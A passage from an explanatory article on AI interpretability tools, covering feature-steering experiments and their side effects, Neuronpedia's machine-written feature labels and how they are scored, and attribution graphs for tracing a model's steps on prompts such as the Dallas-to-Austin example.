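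Durmus et al. (2024), in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, show what this looks like in a reply. They asked the model to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and", and turned up a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness":

- At 0, the model offered several endings, some with "she" and some with "he".
- At 5, it wrote that "she answered politely", then explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field but that there are many male nurses.
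- At 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about getting more men into elementary school teaching.

At a steering strength of 5, the reply is fluent and sensible, and the model is still inside the safe range for knowledge. But it no longer produces "he" as an ending, so a knowledge test can miss an important change.

The researchers ran a bias benchmark called BBQ, which measures how much a model's answers follow stereotypes in nine categories, including age, gender and religion. They also gave the model multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. They kept the steering strength between −5 and 5 in all of these tests.

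| Feature turned up | Change on the subject in its label | Change on another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers up 3.9% | |

Turning up the "Gender bias awareness" feature in the first row made the model more biased, although someone reading the label would probably expect the opposite. Anthropic pointed out that a label gives the topic of the texts that activate a feature, not which way the feature will push the model's answers. Turning this one up may have made the model overemphasise gender. It also changed age bias more than gender bias, although the feature isn't necessarily active in text about age.

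The abortion feature changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the feature about immigrants did, so anyone choosing a feature by its label would have picked the weaker one.

Two features reduced bias as hoped. Turning up "Multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. A feature for neutrality and impartiality lowered bias in all nine categories but slightly reduced accuracy.

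A "neutral" setting can still move a model's answers in a particular political direction. When the researchers turned up a feature for political neutrality, the share of anti-abortion answers rose from 32% to 50%. Anthropic treated 50% as neutral because it is an even split. A policymaker might reasonably approve of that change, but should know that someone decided where the middle is.

Prompting, like steering, can change a model's answers on subjects other than the intended one. In an appendix, Durmus et al. report telling the unsteered model to hold various views on abortion, then measuring its answers on abortion and immigration. It gave the anti-immigration answer 16.3% of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51.45% of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion. These opinions often go together in people, and a model trained on people's writing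 has probably learned the connection. Some of the spillover from the abortion feature may have the same cause.

The test covered 29 features out of millions, and the researchers estimated each probability from only ten samples per question, so small differences in the results may be noise. They concluded that steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

### AxBench: steering against simply asking

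In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting on a much larger scale. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's feature labels and tried to make two small open-weight Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, include each concept in their answers to unrelated instructions. For each concept, they generated replies to ten instructions at 14 steering strengths, using five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result.

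Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and it is 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent, relevant reply that mentions the concept only awkwardly gets C = 1, I = 2 and F = 2, which makes 1.5. A fluent, relevant reply that never mentions it gets 0, and so does a page of "bridge bridge bridge". This is a sensible way to score steering, because anyone can get a high mark for the concept by ruining everything else.

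| Method | Mean score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for steering | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Prompting scored much higher than autoencoder features, and its lead grew with model size. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one, while the features stayed at about 0.17. This is some evidence against the idea that steering with features just needs a bigger model, though both Gemmas are small by commercial standards.

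The method in the fourth row mostly failed for Templeton and colleagues, who suspected it might do better with more examples. Wu and colleagues gave it 72 examples containing each concept and 72 without it, and it outperformed the features.

The features were at a disadvantage because their labels came from an automatic process that Wu and colleagues considered too focused on individual words. In some cases, the researchers may have been amplifying a feature that had little to do with the concept they were scoring. They accepted that this explained at least part of the poor result.

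### The Eiffel Tower Llama

A single well-chosen feature should avoid most of that handicap, and Louapre's feature was unambiguously about the Eiffel Tower. After finding that steering with it was unpredictable on Neuronpedia, he measured the results with AxBench's three scores, using a different language model as the judge.

He first tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts. Below 5, the model behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more and more, but its fluency and relevance dropped abruptly. Above 10, it stopped mentioning the tower and produced strings like "E E E E E". The best setting was 8.5, a little over half the typical length of an activation in that layer and a little under twice the feature's recorded maximum. Even at 8.5, steering worked well on some prompts and failed completely on others.

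He then used 400 other prompts to compare this setting with a plain instruction to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. The instruction scored 1.67 out of 2 and the steered model scored 0.44.

The steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the Eiffel Tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. A reply with exactly those marks would score 1.00, more than twice the actual overall score. The actual score is lower because the harmonic mean is zero for any reply that gets a zero on one of the three measures, and different replies failed on different measures. Quite often, a steered reply either answered normally but left out the tower, or mentioned the tower but failed to give a normal answer.

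Louapre tried three improvements:

- **Clamping instead of adding.** The model mentioned the tower more often, with no loss of fluency. This fits Anthropic's choice for the bridge, but by Louapre's account AxBench had found clamping less effective on the Gemma models. He suggested that clamping might counteract other features that suppress the tower, without having tested this.
- **Discouraging repetition.** He made the model's word choices less random and penalised tokens it had already used. This reduced the gibberish without reducing mentions of the tower.
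- **Steering more features.** He found 19 features for the tower across seven layers and steered two of them, then eight. Fluency and relevance improved, but mentions of the tower fell slightly, so the overall gain was marginal. The features may have been redundant, or his search may have missed the best combination of strengths.

The improved steering still did worse than the instruction, but the prompted model seemed to mention the Eiffel Tower just to comply, without working it into the answer. Some steered replies were odder and more interesting, and Louapre wanted to study cases where the model says it is the Eiffel Tower and then takes it back.

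Louapre, like Anthropic, chose a feature that was easy to interpret, so someone who picks one at random on Neuronpedia will probably get a worse result than he did.

### Did later work overturn AxBench?

Several groups suspected that AxBench was unfair to autoencoder features. The most useful objection is that a feature's label describes the text that activates it, but for steering, people want to know what the feature makes the model write.

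*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compares two features by having a Gemma model continue a sentence beginning "She saw a". One feature, in an early layer, responds to the word "primary". Steering with it at medium strength produced a sentence about a teacher, and at high strength it produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other feature, in a later layer, promotes the word "hair". At the right strength, the model wrote about a girl in the crowd with messy hair, and at a higher strength it repeated "hair" over and over. Only the second feature could steer the model towards the word it was tied to in readable prose.

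Arad and colleagues devised a quick test for this. They turn a feature up while the model reads a neutral phrase, and check whether the words associated with the feature become more likely. On the larger Gemma, keeping only features that did well on this test gave AxBench scores of 0.546 and 0.470 in two layers, where Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140. Other differences in their setup must explain part of the improvement, because Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 before they removed any features. Prompting had scored about 1.07 in both cases.

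Other studies also suggest that steering depends on how features are selected. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), choosing features by their effect on the model's confidence in its next token raised the average score on another small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, from 0.171 to 0.399. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for producing it.

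In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabeled features by matching them to user-applied tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. With the new labels, steering came close to LoRA's score. Prompting also improved, possibly because the new labels were simpler, and it still scored higher than steering. They thought prompting was an almost unfair comparison, since companies train chatbots to follow instructions. They described steering as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product.

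AxBench seems best read with the purpose of steering in mind. Telling a chatbot to mention the Eiffel Tower takes fewer resources than steering it and works better. But steering can test whether a feature affects what the model writes, which an instruction can't do.

The newest and broadest comparison supports AxBench's main finding. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. It checked whether the concept appeared and whether each method worsened fluency, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias or resistance to harmful requests. No activation-steering method made the concept appear more strongly than the main prompting method without also doing more damage overall. Damage generally grew with the strength of the concept. On prompts unlike those used to build the steering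 methods, the concept often still appeared, but the replies became less fluent and less relevant.

Yang and colleagues found that adjustable strength let some methods push a concept further than the prompt could, so Goodfire was right that it offers something an instruction doesn't. Goodfire's post didn't mention the downside of increasing the strength.

Nearly all of this later evidence comes from models with nine billion parameters or fewer. Anthropic's evaluation used a much more capable commercial model, but its comparison with prompting was preliminary. It is still unclear whether steering would degrade a 2026 frontier model less than it degraded these earlier models.

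### What a hands-on user can learn

The biggest advantage of Neuronpedia's page over Golden Gate Claude is that users can test their own predictions. They can read a feature's label, write down what they expect the model to say, then move the slider and compare. Golden Gate Claude's result was announced in advance. Neuronpedia's instructions don't suggest making a prediction first, but it takes only a few seconds.

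Seeing the two replies side by side also makes for a better comparison, but chatbots normally choose words partly at random, so the replies can differ even if the steering did nothing. Setting the temperature, which controls that randomness, to 0 makes both models pick the most likely token every time, so any difference should come from the steering. A user can also type "mention the Eiffel Tower in every reply" and read the left-hand column to see what prompting alone does, which gives a rough version of Louapre's main comparison in a few minutes.

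Trying several strengths also shows users how unevenly a feature can respond, which a fixed demo can't. A user who sees a feature do nothing at 5, produce a joke at 8 and destroy the sentence at 11 is unlikely to believe that engineers can precisely control each concept in a model. The user may still misread a failure, since a feature that seems inert may only need a different strength or question.

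Side effects are much harder to notice in a chat. Anthropic discovered that a gender feature changed age bias because it had run a test about age. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) makes the general point that a side effect can appear only if the prompt allows for it. The paper uses six sets of prompts to track how steering one behaviour changed 67 others. A user who asks a steered model five questions about Paris will probably think the steering had fewer side effects than it did.

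These tools suit technically curious users best. A journalist or policymaker with ten minutes can open one of Neuronpedia's presets or saved examples, but someone else has again chosen a feature and strength that work.

Little information is available about who uses these tools. Neuronpedia's instructions state the hourly limit but not the number of users, and Goodfire's post mentions customers but not how many there are. Neither reports a test of what users learned. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a small trial in which Danish undergraduates rated steered text, and the students generally gave higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini on some measures. The trial checked the AI judge and did not test the students' understanding of steering.

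## Neuronpedia: browsing millions of labelled features

Neuronpedia offers steering, but most of the site is a reference work on the internals of open-weight models. Its search covers 50 million features and other directions, too many to look through one by one, so visitors have to rely on the labels. Language models wrote most of these labels.

### From a game to a research platform

Neuronpedia began with data from OpenAI. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2, a much older model (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). They also built a viewer for browsing the results, which included neurons for similes and one for breaks in a pattern. Willison (2023), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, called it "fascinating" and quoted a passage about a further step, in which OpenAI grouped similar descriptions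 and had GPT-4 name each group.

That summer, Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, combined OpenAI's data with Neel Nanda's collection of neuron data to make a reference site for a small version of GPT-2. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site soon became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players looked at texts that activated a neuron and explained what the texts had in common. Lin wanted the game to connect the general public with AI safety, so it required no technical knowledge.

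Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and a language model scored each one. Half scored higher than GPT-4's, which suggests that players and GPT-4 were about equally good, although the comparison was imperfect because players could see existing explanations. Unlike Golden Gate Claude, the game gave players feedback on whether they had understood. They had to work out what a neuron responded to, and they got a low score if their explanation didn't help predict its activations. Lin announced the game on forums about AI safety and effective altruism, so the scores are weak evidence of how the general public would have done.

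Lin ended the game in early 2024 after deciding that it served only one part of one research question. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* set out a new plan to host features from sparse autoencoders, along with tools for studying them. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, helped set the direction, and the Long Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid for a year of work.

In March 2025, Lin released the site's code and data so that anyone could run a copy. The data covered 11 models, included over 50 million explanations and took up more than four terabytes. By November 2026 the site had more than five terabytes. Neuronpedia lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. Anthropic also publishes some of its tools there, so the site isn't fully independent of the laboratories whose work it displays.

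The newest post on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, is dated November 9, 2026, and returns to the site's original subject, neurons. It announces 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. If all of those explanations describe the new neurons, at most 15% of the neurons have one. The community explanations were not necessarily written by people. Users can still write explanations and vote on them, but they can also press a button to have a language model write one, and the site then shows their username beside it.

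### What is on a feature page

A typical page has five main parts:

- one or more labels, often with the name of the model that wrote each one
- the texts, out of a large sample, in which the feature was most active
- the output words that the feature promotes and suppresses most, under the headings "positive logits" and "negative logits"
- the activation density, which is the share of tokens in the sample on which the feature was active at all
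- a box where visitors can type a sentence and see whether the feature responds

At the end of a run, a language model scores every word in its vocabulary by comparing the final activation with a direction for that word. The site finds the words a feature promotes by making the same comparison with the feature's direction in place of the final activation. It multiplies the matching numbers in the two directions and adds the results. In the earlier toy model, the bridge direction was (1, 0). If the direction for "toll" were (0.8, 0.3), the bridge feature would promote "toll" with a value of 0.8, and if the direction for "baguette" were (−0.5, 0.7), the feature would suppress "baguette" with a value of −0.5.

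EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses these lists to sharpen labels, because they indicate what a feature does to the output and not just which texts activate it. However, the calculation skips the layers between the feature and the output, so it is a rough guide, especially for features near the start of the model.

The example texts that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading, so the 2024 announcement called live testing crucial for checking one's understanding of a feature.

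### Reading a page about dogs

One Neuronpedia page gives five labels for the same feature. Shortened, they are:

1. dogs as pets, often after "your" or "my", and their activities, training and care
2. dogs, their activities, and handling or training
3. dog behaviour and interactions
4. training and handling dogs, particularly for tracking or scent work
5. dog walking accessories

These can't all be right, because the fifth is much narrower than the third. Someone who saw only the fifth would expect the feature not to activate on a sleeping puppy.

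The promoted words help to choose between the labels. The strongest are "dog" (1.73), "dogs" (1.63) and "canine" (1.54), and "puppy" (1.43) is also in the top ten. The list has no words for leashes, collars or scents, so the broader labels look better. The suppressed words include one in Cyrillic script, the German "Personendaten" (personal data) and the surname Heinemann. They have no obvious connection to each other or to dogs, and the strongest value is only −0.75, so they are probably noise.

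The density is 0.243%, meaning the feature is active on about one token in 410. Mentions of dog walking accessories are far rarer than that. Even the word "dog" is probably rarer, so the feature may stay active through whole passages about dogs, or respond weakly to texts about related subjects, as Claude's bridge feature did. A weak response counts toward the density as much as a strong one.

All five labels could also be wrong because they describe only what a text is about. The promoted words show that the feature also makes the model more likely to write "dog". It may be most active just before that word, for instance on "my" in "I went out to walk my", which would fit the first label's remark about "your" and "my". The feature would then be partly a prediction of the next word, which none of the labels mentions.

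The test box can settle much of this if a visitor chooses sentences on which the labels disagree. Here is what three of the possible readings predict, with a fourth added for comparison:

| Test sentence | Dogs in general | Dog training | Dog walking accessories | The letters "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The puppy slept by the fire. | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Our poodle learned to follow a scent. | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
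| She hung the leash by the door. | Perhaps | Perhaps | Active | Inactive |
| The bishop defended church dogma. | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The fourth reading is a real problem elsewhere on the site. For a feature at the very start of Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia shows one label about tokens that contain the letters "dog" and another about the word "dog" and related terms, from hot dogs to animals. To find out which is better, a visitor has to try a word like "dogma", which most people wouldn't think to do after reading a plausible label.

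### How a language model writes a label, and how another one scores it

OpenAI's method from 2023 is still available on the site, with newer models doing the writing, under the name Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*. It works like this:

1. A program collects texts in which the neuron or feature is strongly active, and records how active it is at each token.
2. A language model reads these texts and numbers, then writes a description.
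3. A second language model sees only the description and some text, and predicts how active the neuron or feature will be at each token.
4. A program compares the predictions with the real numbers. The closer the match, the higher the score.

The usual measure of the match is the correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose an imaginary feature responds to dogs as animals, and we test two labels on "My dog ate a hot dog":

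| | My | dog | ate | a | hot | dog | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual strength | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Predicted from "dogs as pets" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "the word 'dog'" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.64 |

The first label scores clearly higher, but only because the sentence mentions a hot dog. If the sentence had been "My dog ate a sausage", both labels would have led to the same predictions and the same score. A mistake in a label lowers its score only if it changes the predictions for the texts used in scoring.

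Newer labelling methods give the model different evidence. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* supplies 24 tokens around the point of strongest activation in each text, plus the ten most promoted words, and relies on the model to infer the explanation. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* is an attempt to reproduce the method Anthropic used for the features in its attribution graphs. EleutherAI's prompt tells the model to list up to five interesting tokens, note what the texts share, and list the words that the neuron promotes before writing its explanation.

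EleutherAI also developed a simpler way of scoring, which the site calls Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*. The judging model sees a text with some tokens highlighted and answers yes or no: given this label, should the feature be active on them? The test uses 100 texts in which the feature is active, ten from each of ten bands between the weakest activations and the strongest. It adds 100 texts in which the feature is inactive, with random tokens highlighted. The score is

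score = (TP/P + TN/N) / 2

where TP/P is the share of active texts that the judge gets right and TN/N is the share of inactive ones. Guessing at random gives about 0.5.

Sampling weak activations is a real improvement, because it penalises a label that fits only the strongest examples. The method is much easier on labels that are too broad. With some invented results for the dog feature:

| Label | Active texts right | Inactive texts right | Score |
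|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 90 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 0.945 |
| Animals | 92 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 0.935 |
| Dog walking accessories | 15 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 0.570 |

The score for the label "animals" barely drops, because few random texts are about cats or horses. The test would reveal the mistake only if it deliberately included such texts.

### How labels go wrong

Labels often have no score. Neuronpedia's page for feature 12,869 in layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B has three automatic labels, each by a different model and each marked "No Scores". One is about academic and professional actions related to research, another is "Tokens following common verbs", and the third is the list "design, making money, answer questions, exchange information". The feature mostly promotes brackets and quotation marks, which don't obviously support any of these labels. A feature in layer 20 has a similar mismatch. Its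 labels mention code, abbreviations and numbers, while the words it promotes include "and", "to", "for" and "has".

A labeller may see only a tiny fraction of a feature's activations. The first of these pages used a sample of 36,864 texts of 128 tokens each, about 4.7 million tokens, and gives a density of 1.053%. If the density comes from the same sample, the feature was active on about 50,000 tokens. In one case where the labelling model's notes appeared on the site, the model had worked from the ten tokens with the strongest activations. Ten examples may be enough for a feature that responds to a single word, but they are a poor basis for describing 50,000 activations, most of them weaker.

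A label based on only a few examples can also be too specific. According to Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5-turbo described one feature in an older Gemma model as text about getting a dog, naming it, and "historical references to animal sacrifices". Most likely, one of the strongest examples mentioned sacrifices.

The opposite problem, labels that are too broad, is as old as the method. Bills and colleagues credit their teammate Leo Gao with first noticing it in 2023. On the current site, GPT-5-mini labelled one feature as sentences that report facts, data or findings, which describes a large share of all writing. Better instructions can help. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) explain in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that when Neuronpedia added an OpenAI model trained only on Python code, the existing methods kept producing labels like "snippets of code".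 They wrote a labelling method for Python, which gave more useful labels such as "for loop and its iterable".

A stronger labelling model doesn't remove the ambiguity. GPT-5-mini labelled one feature of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b as responding to percentages, especially in finance, while GPT-5 labelled it as responding to problems about fixed-rate securities. Neither label indicates any uncertainty, but a user could help settle the question by entering a sentence like "Unemployment fell to 4%" in the test box and checking whether the feature responds.

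Other confusion comes from the dictionary of features rather than the labels. With a bigger dictionary, an autoencoder often splits one broad feature into several narrower ones. In a single layer of gpt-oss-20b, separate features have labels about gender-focused discourse, gender stereotypes of boys and girls, and gender bias in science and technology. A visitor who searches for "gender" and opens the first result has found only one of several gender features, and turning it down wouldn't remove the concept from the model. Three other features, also in one layer, have nearly the same label, the marker that opens a text. The labels may be missing a real difference between the three, or there may be none worth naming.

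Neurons have the reverse problem of mixing unrelated concepts. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that methods that write a label in one pass struggle to describe such neurons. Its alternative breaks a neuron's activations into small components of meaning, groups them, and revises a description of each group by checking it against the neuron's activations. Describing these neurons well matters more now that Neuronpedia has added 8.6 million neurons.

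Some labels are broken. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small, cheap model, labelled one feature "M". For another, the site published pages of the model's reasoning, which breaks off at "Let's reconsider", in place of a label.

Many labels seem accurate. Three models all labelled one Gemma feature as being about density, and Neuronpedia's page for a GPT-2 feature that promotes "ica", "icas" and "ican" leaves little doubt about what the feature does. GPT-3.5-turbo's label for it also included "apestica", which isn't a word. Matching labels are reassuring, but they aren't independent confirmation if the models were all given the same few texts.

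### Who uses the site?

Neither the home page nor Lin's 2025 post gives visitor numbers. The site provides a citation for researchers to use but gives no count of the papers that have used it. The evidence about the site's audience is therefore indirect, and most of it suggests an audience of researchers.

AxBench and Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment both relied on Neuronpedia, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba all have work on the site. Hobbyists and people learning the field also use it, as shown by the smaller projects that Lin and colleagues featured in April 2026. In one, a physical scientist used a method from systems biology to study attribution graphs. In another, someone taking an online course in interpretability built a tool for replicating papers. The usernames beside labels also point to such users. On the page for a feature about animal training, two users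 had each asked a different model for a new label.

The site's own descriptions are mixed on whether it is for the public or for researchers. The subtitle of Lin's 2025 post offers "Interpretability tools for absolutely everyone, for free", but the first section gives the purpose as accelerating interpretability research. The 2024 announcement was written for readers who already knew about sparse autoencoders, with more accessible documentation promised for later.

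The best starting point for a beginner is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a demo hosted on the site and described there as a "beginner-friendly introduction". It explains that language models are "grown, not designed", and it has clickable tips with caveats and technical details. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) explained activations and features in plain language and invited readers to try the demo. The follow-up was aimed less at the public. Google DeepMind (2025) addressed its hopes for the new release to the AI research community, and the accompanying demo, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), directed newcomers to the 2024 introduction.

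Google PAIR, a Google team that makes visual explainers, has also used the site for teaching. It put the Gemma Scope demo at the end of an article, below a searchable map of 16,384 features. A large share of the features concern programming, which probably reflects the training data. Language models named both the features and the groups they belong to, so the title of a region on the map is a model's summary of labels, not something the autoencoder produced.

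The introduction suits patient members of the public, but most of the site doesn't, because someone who came to learn what a feature is will find "negative logits" and a layer code on an ordinary feature page. Technically curious users get far more from the site, since they can form a theory about a feature and test it within a minute. Journalists are more likely to use a single page, because each one has its own link and can go straight into an article. The feature's label is therefore the part most likely to reach the public, and a journalist who wants to quote a label should first type in a few sentences that could prove it wrong.

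Neither the home page nor the introduction reports a test of what visitors learn. A visitor can improvise one by covering the labels, reading the example texts, writing a description, and using the box to see whether the description predicts anything. Lin's players did something similar in 2023, in a game that also kept score.

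## Attribution-graph explorers: following a model's steps from prompt to answer

A feature page on Neuronpedia covers one feature, but a model's answer usually depends on many features in different layers. An attribution graph is meant to show how these features combine on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) explains how to build one. Anthropic published it alongside *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which uses the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

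The best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas. The model might have memorised an association between these words and Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital. Both would produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

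### How to build a graph

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's numbers separately. Most MLP neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the MLPs with a transcoder. A transcoder has a dictionary of features like a sparse autoencoder's, but instead of rewriting an activation, it takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for a step of the computation. The researchers preferred a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from the residual stream at one layer can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

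a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)·x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the layer's MLP. Training determines the numbers in E and D. JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The researchers also trained one with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model. When the transcoder replaced every MLP in the small model, the top choice for the next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy tokens, which the model predicted with more than 80% confidence, but 50% agreement is still too low for the transcoder to explain the model by itself.

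For each prompt, the researchers therefore run the real model, measure the difference between the transcoder's prediction and each MLP's true output, and add it back as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from every earlier one, at their values in the real run. They do the same with the factors the model uses to rescale its activations. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

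With all this fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum, and each term in the sum becomes an edge in the graph:

edge from s to t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

The nodes in an attribution graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the most likely next tokens and the error terms. The weight from node s to node t is how much one unit of activation at s adds to the input of t, summed over every path through the residual stream and attention layers, with attention patterns held fixed. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method can't trace what caused them.

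### The Dallas prompt with small numbers

With some invented numbers, and ignoring thresholds, the calculation is easy to follow. Suppose the token "Dallas" adds 4 to the input of a Texas feature and an error node adds 1, giving the feature a strength of 5. The tokens "capital" and "state" add 3 and 1 to a feature that promotes the names of capitals, which researchers would label "say a capital". It has a strength of 4. The two features then raise or lower the scores of possible answers:

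| Source | Austin | Houston | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, strength 5 | 5 × 0.6 = 3 | 5 × 0.6 = 3 | 5 × (−0.2) = −1 |
| "Say a capital", strength 4 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 4 × (−0.3) = −1.2 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Error | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The Texas feature supports Houston as much as Austin, and the "say a capital" feature supports Sacramento as much as Austin. The model answers "Austin" because both features support it.

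Real graphs are messier and often include shortcuts. In the small model's graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, features for Michael Jordan raise the score of "basketball" through features about basketball, but they also connect directly to the answer.

A program then calculates how much each node influences the answer and uses this to prune the graph. In the example, 55% of Austin's score comes from the Texas feature, which gets 80% of its input from "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" is therefore 0.55 × 0.8, or 44%. The error nodes contribute 9% directly and another 11% through the Texas feature, so a fifth of Austin's score is unexplained. By default, the program keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to cover about 80% of the total influence, then prunes the edges between them more lightly. Pruning usually removes about nine nodes in ten.

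### Swapping the state

An attribution graph describes the corrected copy, so researchers have to test it by changing features in the real model. In the example, they could turn the Texas feature off and set a California feature to 5. If the California feature's weight is 0.6 for Sacramento and −0.2 for the two Texan cities, Sacramento gets 3 + 2 = 5, while Austin falls to 1.5 and Houston to −2.

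Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, ran this experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the small Google model used in many of the steering studies. They found the Texas features in the graph for the Dallas prompt, and the California features in a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". They then reran the Dallas prompt with the strengths of the Texas features multiplied by −4 and the California features set to ten times their original strength.

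| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 30.3% |
| San | Not in the top five | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |

This is good evidence that the model represents the state separately from the request for a capital, because the researchers changed one and the model still responded to the other. The runner-up, "San", is probably the start of San Francisco or San Diego, cities in the right state that aren't its capital.

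The size of the changes is a reason for caution, because setting the Texas features to zero should have been enough if the graph had captured everything the model uses to represent Texas. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features well past zero, and they suspected that their interventions captured only part of each mechanism. In many of their tests, they tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

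Some successful tests are also less impressive than they look. If a graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, turning A down will almost automatically turn B down, because the researchers calculated the edge from the same weights that carry A's effect to B. A more demanding test is whether the effects further along, including the effect on the final answer, also match the graph.

### What opened in May 2025

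On May 29, 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a free library for making these graphs. Hanna and Piotrowski had written it as Anthropic fellows. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, added it to the site so that people could use it without programming. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps and invited readers to explore some that the company's researchers had not yet analysed.

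Visitors can browse the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku from the paper, but they can make new ones only for open-weight models. The site started with Gemma-2-2B. The library now supports models with up to 27 billion parameters, according to PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, a download page for the code, which also lists the viewer's main controls. A session on Neuronpedia goes roughly like this:

1. Type a prompt that stops just before the word you want to explain, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and click "Generate Graph". The graph appears within seconds.
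2. Click a node to see its strongest incoming and outgoing edges. If it's a feature, the site also shows its label and the texts that activate it.
3. Hold Ctrl or Cmd and click a node to pin it, which copies it into a separate, smaller diagram.
4. Hold G and click several pinned nodes to group them, then give the group a name.
5. Click "Steer", choose a strength for a node or group, and see how the model's answer changes.

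The page's link stores the pinned nodes and groups, so a user can share a finished diagram and the recipient can check it against the full graph.

The last step became available in August 2025. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, demonstrated it on the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Texas" when he turned down the features for "capital", and "Albany", the capital of New York, when he turned down the features for Texas instead. Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". Lin called the first two results "pretty strong evidence" that the proposed steps were right, but not proof.

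The California test is the hardest of the three to pass by luck, because only "Sacramento" counts as a success. Turning down Texas should only stop the model from outputting "Austin", and perhaps make it output another capital, so many answers would have counted as a success.

Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had made almost 5,000 graphs by June 13, about two weeks after the tool launched. That number doesn't show how many people made them or how many went on to test a graph by steering.

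### From hundreds of nodes to a dozen boxes

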